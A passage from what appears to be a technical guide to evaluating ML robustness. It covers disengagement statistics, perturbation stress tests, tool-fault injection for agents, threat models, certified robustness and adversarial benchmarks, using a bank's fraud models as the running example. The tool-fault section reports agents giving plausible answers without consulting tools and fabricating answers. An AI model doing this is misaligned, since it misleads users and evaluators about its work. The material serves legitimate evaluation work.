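| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate | Trend distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | No |
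| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | No |

Waymo had the lowest disengagement rate per mile of the four companies, even though it had the most disengagements and Pony AI the fewest. Waymo's cars drove about 2.7 million miles, while Zoox's drove fewer than 100,000. Raw counts can also be misleading about trends. If a company doubles its mileage and cuts its disengagement rate per mile by a third, it will still report more disengagements than before.

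Pan and colleagues therefore modelled each company's monthly count of disengagements as its mileage multiplied by a rate that could rise or fall steadily. They first estimated the errors by assuming that disengagements follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events, in which the variance of a count equals its average. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as that. Disengagements may come in clusters, such as when a company moves its cars to harder routes, and clustered events carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

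To correct for this, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of the excess, about 1.4 for Waymo, which is why its apparent improvement was no longer statistically significant. The correction left the estimated trend unchanged but widened the error, so the data fit anything from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of about 1%. Over two years, those rates would cut disengagements per mile by nearly three-quarters or raise them by more than a quarter. The analysis therefore doesn't show that Waymo failed to improve, and Pan and colleagues conclude only that monitoring should continue. Cruise's and Pony AI's improvements remained significant after the same correction.

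The disengagement rate is also an imperfect proxy for safe driving. A person often decides when to take over, so a cautious test driver raises the count, and a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody interrupts is not counted. Monthly totals do not show differences between individual cars.

The same method would work for an airline's agent, with requests or tool calls in place of miles. If the agent issued 12 wrong refunds in 4,000 requests in June and 18 in 9,000 requests in July, its error rate fell from 3 per 1,000 to 2, even though the number of errors rose. Pan and colleagues found no public record of agent failures in the field that also includes how much the agents were used. Without that information, collections of incident reports can show what goes wrong, but not how often.

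The bank already has its denominators, but its frauds are unlikely to be independent, because several may come from one stolen card. If B misses the first of them, it may well miss the rest. If the variance of the monthly counts were twice what independent frauds would produce, the 7-point margin on B's monthly recall would grow to about 10 points. The bank could also count each stolen card once, which would make the cases closer to independent. It would then be measuring the share of thefts that B detects rather than the share of fraudulent payments.

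## Stress-testing stability under ordinary disturbances

The bank can't learn much from past payments about how its models will perform when a data feed fails, because few past payments coincided with such a failure. A stress test adds disturbances deliberately. It is worth running even on a model with an excellent held-out score, because models with the same score can respond to disturbances very differently.

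### Why equal scores can hide different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 if β is 0.5 and *D* is 5, and also if β is 0.4 and *D* is 10. Both pairs of values fit early case counts equally well, but an infected person at first infects 2.5 others under the first pair and 4 under the second. In the researchers' simulations, settings that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

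Machine learning has the same underspecification problem. To show this, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, 50 times on the ImageNet photograph collection. They changed only the random seed between runs, which controls the chance elements of training. They then tested the models on ordinary test images and on strongly corrupted copies.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
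|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The models performed almost identically on ordinary images, but the spread in their results was more than 20 times as wide on pixelated ones. A larger and more accurate type of model did much better on pixelated images, scoring 55.5%, but its results also varied more on these than on ordinary images. These models are now old, so the experiment matters for its method rather than its scores.

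Underspecification differs from a fault in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks did predict cancer in the training data, retraining on the same images would probably produce the same fault. If a fault comes from underspecification, however, retraining may remove it or replace it with a different fault. The bank should therefore stress-test the exact model it plans to use, and repeat the test whenever the supplier retrains it, even on the same data.

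### Designing the disturbances

The bank starts from the operating conditions in its plan, such as late data feeds and holiday spending. It also has to work out how each disturbance occurs in practice. Suppose the feed that reports a customer's recent spending is down 5% of the time. A real outage removes that field from every payment for an hour or more. Deleting it from a random 5% of payments would give the right average, but if model B catches far less fraud without the field, that average would hide an hour in which thieves could succeed much more often than usual.

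Each disturbance should leave the right answer unchanged. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to update the answer key. For example, a customer might write, "Cancel my flight if I can get a full refund." The rewording "Cancel my flight and refund me in full" drops the condition, so an agent that follows it correctly may fail the test. If 8 of every 100 rewordings change the right answer but the answer key stays the same, a perfect agent will score only 92%. Changes to numerical data can cause the same problem. If the bank changes a legitimate €40 payment to €4,000, nobody can say whether the new payment is legitimate, so real examples of unusual spending are safer to use.

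*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a procedure that includes such a check. The procedure sorts disturbances into seven families, such as misspellings, layout changes and irrelevant padding, and grades each at five levels of strength. A generated test must pass its family's check before it enters the evaluation. When people do the checking, they should compare the original and altered requests without seeing the system's answers, so that they aren't tempted to excuse its failures.

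Testing disturbances one at a time shows which ones cause a loss, but real disturbances often arrive together. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents on a grid that combines two rates of tool faults with three strengths of rewording. If an agent keeps 90% of its accuracy under each disturbance alone, it should keep about 81% under both (0.9 × 0.9), provided that each causes the same proportional loss with or without the other. A result well below that suggests that one disturbance makes the other worse. Grids need many tasks, but this one used 20, with two runs of each, so for an agent with 80% accuracy the margin of error on each result would be between 12 and 18 percentage points.

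Raising the strength of a disturbance in steps gives a curve, which is more useful than a single result. Engineers do something similar in accelerated testing, where they put a part under extra strain to make it fail sooner. Pan and colleagues extend that method to AI, treating disturbed inputs as one form of strain. Engineers can often convert a result under strain into an expected life in normal use because they know the physics of wear. There is no such conversion for a misspelt request, so evaluators cannot work out the failure rate in use from the failure rate under stress unless they also know how often each disturbance occurs.

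The evaluator should also break down stress-test results by group, as the bank's plan does. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a skin-disease classifier that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. For one of four skin types, the versions' accuracies differed by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.03). This evidence is weak, since four such comparisons would produce at least one result this extreme about 11% of the time by chance alone, and the researchers call it exploratory. But it suggests that retraining could change a gap between groups while overall accuracy stays the same.

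### Corrupted images

The corrupted photographs in the ResNet-50 experiment came from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including simulated snow, to ImageNet's test images at five strengths. Its summary measure is mean corruption error. For each kind of corruption, the calculation is

corruption error = model's error rates added over five strengths / AlexNet's error rates added over the same strengths

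AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is the reference. If a model's five error rates for blur add up to 250 points and AlexNet's add up to 400, the model's corruption error for blur is 250/400, or 62.5%. The mean corruption error is the average of this figure over the 15 kinds of corruption, and lower is better. Without the division by AlexNet's errors, the hardest kinds would influence the average most.

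Adding up the error rates at the five strengths hides how the error rate changes as the disturbance gets stronger. A classifier that gets half the images wrong at every strength has a total of 250 points, and so does one whose error rate rises from 10% to 20%, 40%, 80% and 100%. The second is much better for a scanner that sometimes produces slight blur, but worse for a camera that has to work in a blizzard.

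A model can also get a low mean corruption error just by being more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images to measure how much error the corruption adds.

### Reworded and reformatted requests

For language models, the usual disturbances are changes to the wording or layout of a request. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested 11 models on office tasks such as summarising support cases and answering questions from documents. A judge model, GPT-4.1, compared each model's response to an original prompt with its response to an altered version. If the content differed, it rated the quality of both responses. A model's score is 100 minus the percentage of pairs in which both the content and at least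 one measure of quality changed.

Each model also received the same undisturbed prompt twice. The average score was 94.3, so nearly 6% of pairs differed in content and quality. The drops below are measured from that baseline so that ordinary variation between runs isn't counted as an effect of the disturbance.

| Change to the prompt | Average score | Drop from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, punctuation, tone and similar | 85.5 | 8.8 |
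| Format required for the answer | 84.0 | 10.3 |
| Input in one language, answer in another | 82.1 | 12.3 |
| Whole task in a language other than English | 79.2 | 15.1 |
| Parts of the prompt in a different order | 76.3 | 18.0 |

A company that tested only for typing errors would have missed the larger problems. Users can't reorder a prompt template, but the company's developers can, and they may not realise that the change calls for a retest.

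The averages also obscure failures that would matter to particular buyers. Ministral 3 8B, a small model that came third overall, scored 96.3 when asked for Markdown but 58.0 for YAML, another common text format. Gemma 3 12B never produced valid XML. In both cases, whether a buyer could use the model would depend on an ordinary requirement of their software.

According to the abstract, minor changes reduced performance by "up to 40 percentage points", which fits the fall in Llama 3.1 8B's score from 92.8 to 53.4 when the input and output languages differed. But the score counts any change in quality, including improvements, so it measures how much the responses varied, not how much worse they became. GPT-4.1 also wrote the test data and came second among the models tested. For the tests in other languages, experts checked the translated instructions but nobody checked the translated case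 details, so some of the drop may come from mistranslation.

Studies disagree about which changes do the most harm. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that surface changes hurt most, while paraphrases by a language model were fairly harmless and sometimes improved results. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) found the reverse on three datasets, with older models. Models may have improved since then, or modern models may paraphrase questions into familiar wording that a hurried customer wouldn't use. Testing on real messages would avoid the second problem.

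Even small average losses can change which model looks best. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models and found that replacing words with synonyms lowered scores on a reading test by an average of 3.4 points, while changing the sentence structure lowered them by 2.7. Yet one model rose from 14th place to 9th on that test when the sentence structure changed. *perturber* (2026) cites a study by Romanou and colleagues in which a single disturbance reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases. Models with nearly equal scores can easily switch places, so these reversals are a reason to distrust narrow leads more than wide ones.

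Results from different studies are also hard to compare because each team writes its own code to add typos or reword text. *perturber* is an attempt to fix this with a shared catalogue of 68 precisely defined text changes.

### Tools that time out or return bad data

Agents also depend on tools that can fail. Evaluators usually simulate these failures with a program between the agent and its tools that delays, blocks or alters some of the replies. If the fault rate applies to each tool call, an agent that makes more calls than necessary faces a harder test, because each extra call is another chance of a fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) raises the fault rate in increments from 0 to 0.5 and applies it to each step where a fault is possible. At a rate of 0.2, a task with one such step has a 20% chance of at least one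 fault, while a task with five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵).

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their mix of faults on real reports. They used a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They then injected faults in the same proportions while agents attempted 25 tasks. They tested two sizes of one model and three agent frameworks, and included a control run in which the fault-injection program passed every reply through unaltered.

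The agents' average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, or 40% of their normal performance. More than 90% of runs still finished, so a test that counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one, but two models from one family are too few to show whether size helps in general.

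These losses are far greater than those in the Princeton study, where injected faults barely affected most agents, probably because these faults lasted longer. In the Princeton study a retry could often clear a fault, whereas 91% of the faults in this mix were permanent. Iannillo and colleagues note that people are more likely to report faults that persist, so they present the mix as a stress profile and not as an estimate of what agents encounter in use. A permanent fault may also make a task impossible, and the agent should then tell the user so. If an evaluation gives that honest report the same low score as a fabricated answer, its results can't be used to distinguish careful agents from careless ones.

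Agents can also appear stable because they never encounter the disturbance. In 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection, no fault occurred, and in 17 of those 55 the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool, ignoring the evidence it was supposed to consult. When Iannillo and colleagues excluded the 55 runs, the fall in the average score grew from 60% to 67%. Evaluators should record whether each disturbance reached the system.

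Agents seem to handle obvious faults better than hidden ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) ran five agent set-ups through ten tests for each type of fault. The set-ups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 tests, depending on the type of fault, when tools failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tools ran but returned bad data. For example, an airline's agent can retry after a timeout, but if the booking system returns yesterday's seat map, the agent gets no error message to prompt a retry.

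Tests with AgentChaos, a tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues presented in 2026, support the same conclusion, although they disturb the replies an agent gets from its language model rather than from its tools. According to the software's page, *agentchaos sdk* (2026), faults cut the share of tasks that agents solved at the first attempt by up to 50 percentage points. Truncated and empty replies did more damage than the most severe faults because they passed through the system unnoticed, and they were also among the hardest to diagnose.

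### What the robustness ratio leaves out

A common summary of a stress test is performance under stress divided by normal performance, the ratio Rabanser and colleagues use. Suppose the bank removes or delays some of the data in its test payments, adds unusual spending, and gets these results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in normal conditions | 60% | 85% |
| Recall under stress | 54% | 68% |
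| Ratio | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Frauds caught under stress, of 1,000 | 540 | 680 |
| Frauds missed, normal and stressed | 400 and 460 | 150 and 320 |

A has the better ratio, but B still catches 140 more frauds. The bank's plan requires a model to catch at least 60% of fraud under stress. B meets that requirement even at the lower end of its margin of error (65%), while A falls short even at the upper end (57%). Choosing by the ratio would therefore give the bank the model that misses more fraud in both conditions. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports a real case in which one of the models least affected by disturbances was among the less accurate.

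The ratio is still a reason for caution about B. B's missed frauds more than double under stress, while A's rise by 15%. If each model kept losing recall at its current rate as the disturbances grew, both would catch about 46% of fraud at about 2.3 times the tested strength, and B would do worse than A beyond that point. The bank can't tell from one level of stress whether B would fall behind A, so it needs to measure recall at a range of levels and estimate how severe its outages get.

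The bank should also report the false-alarm rate next to recall at each level of stress. A model that flagged every payment with a missing field would have excellent recall during an outage, but it would block every honest customer whose payment lacked that field.

On a test with two possible answers, guessing gives 50%, so a model that falls from 90% to 60% has a ratio of 0.67 but has lost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The test also can't separate models if the disturbances are so mild that every model stays near its normal score, or so strong that every model ends up near the bottom. For example, ResNet-50's 9.1% under altered contrast leaves little room for a worse model to score lower.

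With small samples, Rabanser and colleagues' cap of 1 on the ratio makes stable agents look slightly fragile. Suppose an agent has 80% accuracy, is unaffected by rewording, and is tested once on each of 100 original tasks and 100 reworded ones. Chance alone will put the ratio of reworded to original accuracy above 1 about as often as below it. If the two sets of results are independent, the cap lowers the average ratio to about 0.97.

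### Effective robustness

Newer models tend to do better than older ones on both ordinary and disturbed data, so it can be hard to say whether a new training method has made a model more stable or only more accurate. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 that tries to separate the two. Researchers test many models on ordinary and shifted data, then fit a curve that predicts accuracy on the shifted data from ordinary accuracy. The measure is how far a model beats the prediction:

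effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the curve predicts

Suppose models with 75% accuracy on ordinary data typically score 40% on shifted data, and models with 85% typically score 52%. A model that scores 75% and 45% has an effective robustness of 5 points. One that scores 85% and 52% has none, although it gets more cases right in both conditions. A developer looking for better training methods would want to study the first model, while a customer would usually do better to buy the second. The bank can't calculate effective robustness for A and B because it has only two models, and a line fitted to two points always passes through both.

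The measure depends on ordinary accuracy predicting shifted accuracy reasonably well, and the evidence for this is mixed. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that larger image models trained on more data improved on many stress tests roughly in step with their gains on ordinary tests. Among their own 50 copies of ResNet-50, however, they found no clear correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and on any of the corruptions they examined. They also built 1,000 versions of a genetic model that predicts pressure in the eye, using data from mostly British people. A version's performance on other British people was only weakly related to its performance on people from other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

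These findings are compatible. The copies of ResNet-50 differed by only about a tenth of a point on ordinary images, leaving almost no variation to predict from. Across models whose accuracy ranges from 60% to 90%, a trend can be strong even if chance puts each model a few points above or below it. But a different seed alone could move ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated images by more than 2 points, so a developer who trains one model with a new method and finds 2 points of effective robustness should train several more before crediting the method.

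The bank could reasonably expect B to catch more fraud under stress too, because B's recall was 25 points higher in the ordinary test. If the two models had been one point apart, the bank could have learned almost nothing from that test about which would do better when a feed failed.

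## Testing resilience to deliberate attack

Random faults in a data feed affect easy and hard payments alike, while a fraudster looks for payments that the bank's model will miss. An average is therefore a reasonable summary of performance under ordinary noise, but the worst case is the relevant figure for an attack. Suppose thieves can spend money from a stolen card in ten ways, and model B catches 85% of the fraud in nine of them but only 5% in the tenth. If thieves chose at random, B would catch 77%. Once they learn about the tenth way, they will all use it, and B will catch 5%.

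An evaluator testing for the worst case has to decide beforehand what the attacker can do, because no system can withstand every attack. For example, a thief who could rewrite a bank's records could get any payment approved, and someone who could replace a whole photograph could get any label they liked from an image classifier.

### Describing the attacker

Security researchers call this description a threat model. It covers what the attacker knows, what access they have, how much they can change or try, and what they want. The bank might write down the following.

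| Assumption | The bank's version |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The thief knows what kind of model the bank uses and which details it considers, but not its exact settings |
| Access | The thief can attempt payments and see only whether each one goes through |
| Budget | The thief has up to five attempts per card, and can choose the amount, time and shop but can't alter the cardholder's past spending |
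| Goal | The thief wants to get at least one payment through |

A saboteur who wanted the bank to block honest customers would have a different goal, so the bank would need a separate test.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) advises assuming, at a minimum, that the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can submit inputs to it. It also rejects artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a system is no more robust if finding a harmful input takes ten seconds instead of one. The bank's limit of five attempts is different because the bank can enforce it by blocking the card.

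A claim about resilience should state what it assumes about the attacker so that others can test it. Athalye and colleagues give the example of claiming 90% accuracy when the attacker has full access to the model and can change each pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

The attacker's goal also affects the result. Making a classifier give one particular wrong label is harder than making it give any wrong label, so a system will look more resilient if the test counts an attack as successful only when it produces that particular label.

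### Robust accuracy and its two limits

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system gets right and would still get right after any change within the stated limits. Evaluators can rarely calculate it exactly, because there are too many possible changes to try. But they can find an upper bound by attacking the system and a lower bound by mathematical certification.

Suppose an image classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right. Attacks then find permitted changes that make it misclassify 350 of those 900. The evaluator proves that no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer on another 420.

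| Result | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 100 |
| Right at first, but broken by an attack | 350 |
| Right, with neither a successful attack nor a proof | 130 |
| Right and certified | 420 |

Robust accuracy on this test is therefore between 42% and 55%. A stronger attack might lower the upper limit, and a better method of proof might raise the lower one. The 130 unresolved inputs may all be robust or all be fragile, because a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. The range applies only to these 1,000 inputs, and sampling error widens it to about 39% to 58% for the population they came from.

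When evaluators use several attacks, they should count an input as broken if any of them succeeds, because an attacker can try them all. Suppose two attacks each break 200 of the 900 inputs, with 50 in common. Robust accuracy would appear to be 70% under either attack alone, but together they break 350 inputs, which lowers the upper limit to 55%.

The two limits are sometimes so close that we know a model's robustness almost exactly. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a small classifier with a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and attacks show that it is at most 32.64%. However, this model classifies only 44.73% of images correctly even without an attack.

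The bank should apply the same idea to recall instead of accuracy, because accuracy would barely fall even if model B missed every fraud. Honest customers don't try to evade B, so the bank should alter only the fraudulent payments. It should count a fraud as caught only if B flags every version the testers try.

### How certification works

One of the main methods of certification is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee. The method turns an ordinary classifier into a new one that takes a vote over noisy copies of each image:

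1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on these copies and note the most common label.
3. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and calculate *p*, a cautious estimate of how often noisy copies receive that label.
4. If *p* is more than one half, return the label and a certified radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

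The radius is

σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.9, this number is 1.28. With σ at 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

The method works because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If that distance is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. When *p* is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, a change of 0.3 can reduce the label's share of the vote to 75% at worst. A change of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, and beyond that another label could win.

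The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because *p* is estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues limited the chance of certifying too large a radius to 0.1% for each image. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies received the same label, the cautious estimate of *p* would be about 0.897, and the radius would shrink slightly to 0.63.

A radius of 0.64 is small. It is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that radius, an attacker could change one value by 163 brightness levels, 100 values by 16 levels each, or 1,000 values by 5 levels each. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by less than half a level. A common test on the ImageNet photographs lets the attacker change every value by 4 levels, which can add up to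 a distance of 6.1.

The certificate doesn't cover a rotated photograph or a sticker on a road sign if the change to the pixels exceeds the radius, which it easily can. It shows only that the label won't change within that radius, so the label may still be wrong. The distance means little for card payments, because a thief can easily choose a different shop but can't change last month's spending, and a single sum of squared changes doesn't capture that difference.

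Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet image in the 2019 experiments. Voting over only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then gave no answer for 12% of images. An attacker can cause such refusals on purpose, which matters if staff have to deal with every case the system declines.

Another approach limits how far a classifier's scores can move when the input changes by a given distance. Suppose an image's score is 2 points above the level at which its label would change, and the score can move by at most 4 points per unit of distance. Then no change smaller than 0.5 units can alter the label. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that these classifiers need only one run to produce a certificate.

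### Why weak attacks flatter a defence

The upper limit depends on how good the attacks are. If a tester's attacks broke only 100 of the 900 inputs in the earlier example, the upper limit for the same classifier would be 80% instead of 55%. A developer who wants a high score therefore has little reason to look for a stronger attack.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. A gradient describes how small changes to an input would affect the classifier's output, and many attacks use it to guide their search for harmful inputs. If a defence makes the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless, the search stalls, but the harmful inputs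 still exist and another search may find them.

Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for these seven defences, keeping to the limits each paper set. They completely defeated six and partly defeated the seventh. The accuracy of one defence, PixelDefend, fell from a claimed 46% under attack to 9%. Adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacked images, did not hide the classifier's gradients, and the researchers' attacks did not invalidate the claims made for it.

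Some test results can suggest that the attack itself is faulty. An attacker with no limit on the changes could replace the whole image, so an attack that still fails is probably faulty. An attacker who knows everything about the model should also do at least as well as one who can only submit inputs. If the second does better, the first attack has probably got stuck. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs but warn that they may not catch every case. Other researchers began to treat the list as sufficient proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

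A better safeguard is an adaptive test, in which testers who know the finished defence design an attack for it. If the developer then changes the defence, the testers have to adapt the attack again. Measured resistance can fall for language models too when testers adapt to the defence.

### Standard attacks and the state of image classifiers

Researchers also needed a way to compare defences without designing a new attack for each. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In an earlier large study, almost every defence had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than its original paper reported. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive tests, so that developers can't do well just by building defences against AutoAttack.

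The best-known table on RobustBench uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest figure from any listed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
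| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Top-ranked model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

Stable Neural ODE lost 7 points under a further attack, and MeanSparse lost first place. Readers who look only at the AutoAttack column will rank them wrongly. For example, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which mainly studies the accuracy that classifiers lose through robust training, uses that column and calls MeanSparse the most robust model.

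In April 2026 the newest entries in this table still dated from 2024. This is only weak evidence that progress has stopped, because fewer people may be submitting models. But the problem is clearly unsolved even in this narrow setting, since the top model fails on about a quarter of the images. Robust accuracy is lower on harder collections. The best RobustBench figure for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, is 42.66%. On ImageNet, Bunzel's average for 30 robust models is 46.69%, even though the attacker can change each value by at most 4 levels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all models without robust training fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack.

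A perfect score on attacked CIFAR-10 images may be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small study in which people labelled about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attacks had altered roughly 10% of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. The top model's score should therefore be compared with about 90%, not 100%, which leaves a gap of 16 points. The paper estimates that closing this gap with existing methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 advanced chips.

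Some researchers doubt that the test is realistic. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), simple software can detect nearly all the images that AutoAttack alters at the 8-level limit, so a real system could reject them. This is a fair objection to treating the score as a forecast of real attacks, but detection might still fail against an attacker who expected it. Athalye and colleagues tested one detector against attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the altered images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

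Certified results have improved as well. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 41.2% of ImageNet images within a distance of 0.14, using classifiers designed to limit how much their scores change. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the leaderboard's 73.71%, but the leaderboard's attacker can move an image by up to 1.7, about 12 times as far. At a distance of 1, the certified figure for ImageNet was 22.4%. Cohen and colleagues had reached 37% at that distance in 2019 using smoothing, though smoothing's guarantees carry a small chance of error and their figure came from a sample of 500 images.

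### Repeated attempts

These figures describe what happens to each input within fixed limits, but an attacker on a live system can often try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a test with one attempt per case will find that the system resists 98% of attacks. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

This is the same calculation as pass@k, except that a success is a successful attack. To keep the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be no more than about 0.1%. Testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success to show that with 95% confidence.

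Real attempts may not be independent. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating the same failed attempt will never help. If the attacker learns from each failure, the chance of success may be well above 64%. Evaluators should therefore let testers use the whole budget in the threat model and learn from each attempt, and should report the success rate within that budget as well as per attempt.

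The bank can limit how many attempts a thief gets. Model B misses 15% of past frauds, so a thief with five independent attempts would have a 56% chance of getting at least one payment through. If the bank blocked the card after the first flagged payment, the thief's first payment would still have a 15% chance of succeeding, but if it failed, the thief could not try again. The bank would also block more honest customers' cards, because two-thirds of B's flags are false alarms.

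## Weighing robustness against accuracy and bias

In the bank's results, model B catches more fraud than model A, both normally and under stress, but A loses a smaller share of its recall under stress and spreads its false alarms more evenly between customer groups. If these properties necessarily conflict, the bank has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Otherwise, it can ask a supplier for a model that does well on all of them.

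### Whether resistance to attack must cost accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that this loss may be unavoidable and constructed an example in which it is.

The classifier in the example has to choose between two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. The average is then typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

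An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the weak features' average from 0.03 to −0.03, so a classifier that relies on those features will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

No classifier can get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier gets at most a share δ of unaltered cases wrong, the share it gets right under this attack is at most

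*p*/(1 − *p*) × δ

where *p* is how often the strong feature matches the label. With *p* at 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

More training data would not raise the limit, which arises because the strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier must get at least four-fifths of those cases right by following the weak features when they contradict the strong one. The attacker can create the same contradiction in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these from the genuine contradictions, so it gets at most a fifth of them right, or 19% of all cases. In the other 5%, the attack makes every feature point to the wrong label.

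Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image collections aren't like this. They measured the distance between the closest images from different classes. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031, so even if it moved both images towards each other, they would still be at least 0.15 apart. After they excluded a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, the separation in all four collections they examined was at least three times the size of the usual attack.

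If images from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, a classifier can have perfect accuracy and perfect resistance to changes smaller than *r*. It only needs to pick the class nearest to the input. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2*r* from any other. A change smaller than *r* leaves it less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the others, so the label stays the same. This guarantee does not apply to the example by Tsipras and colleagues, where the two classes overlap and the attack is as large as the gap between their averages on each weak feature.

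The reply is convincing for tidy photograph collections, but less so for card payments. A thief's payment can match an honest one in every detail the bank records, leaving no distance between the two classes. The nearest-class classifier also requires complete knowledge of where each class lies, which no finite set of examples can provide. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against assuming that developers can learn a robust and accurate classifier from data just because one exists.

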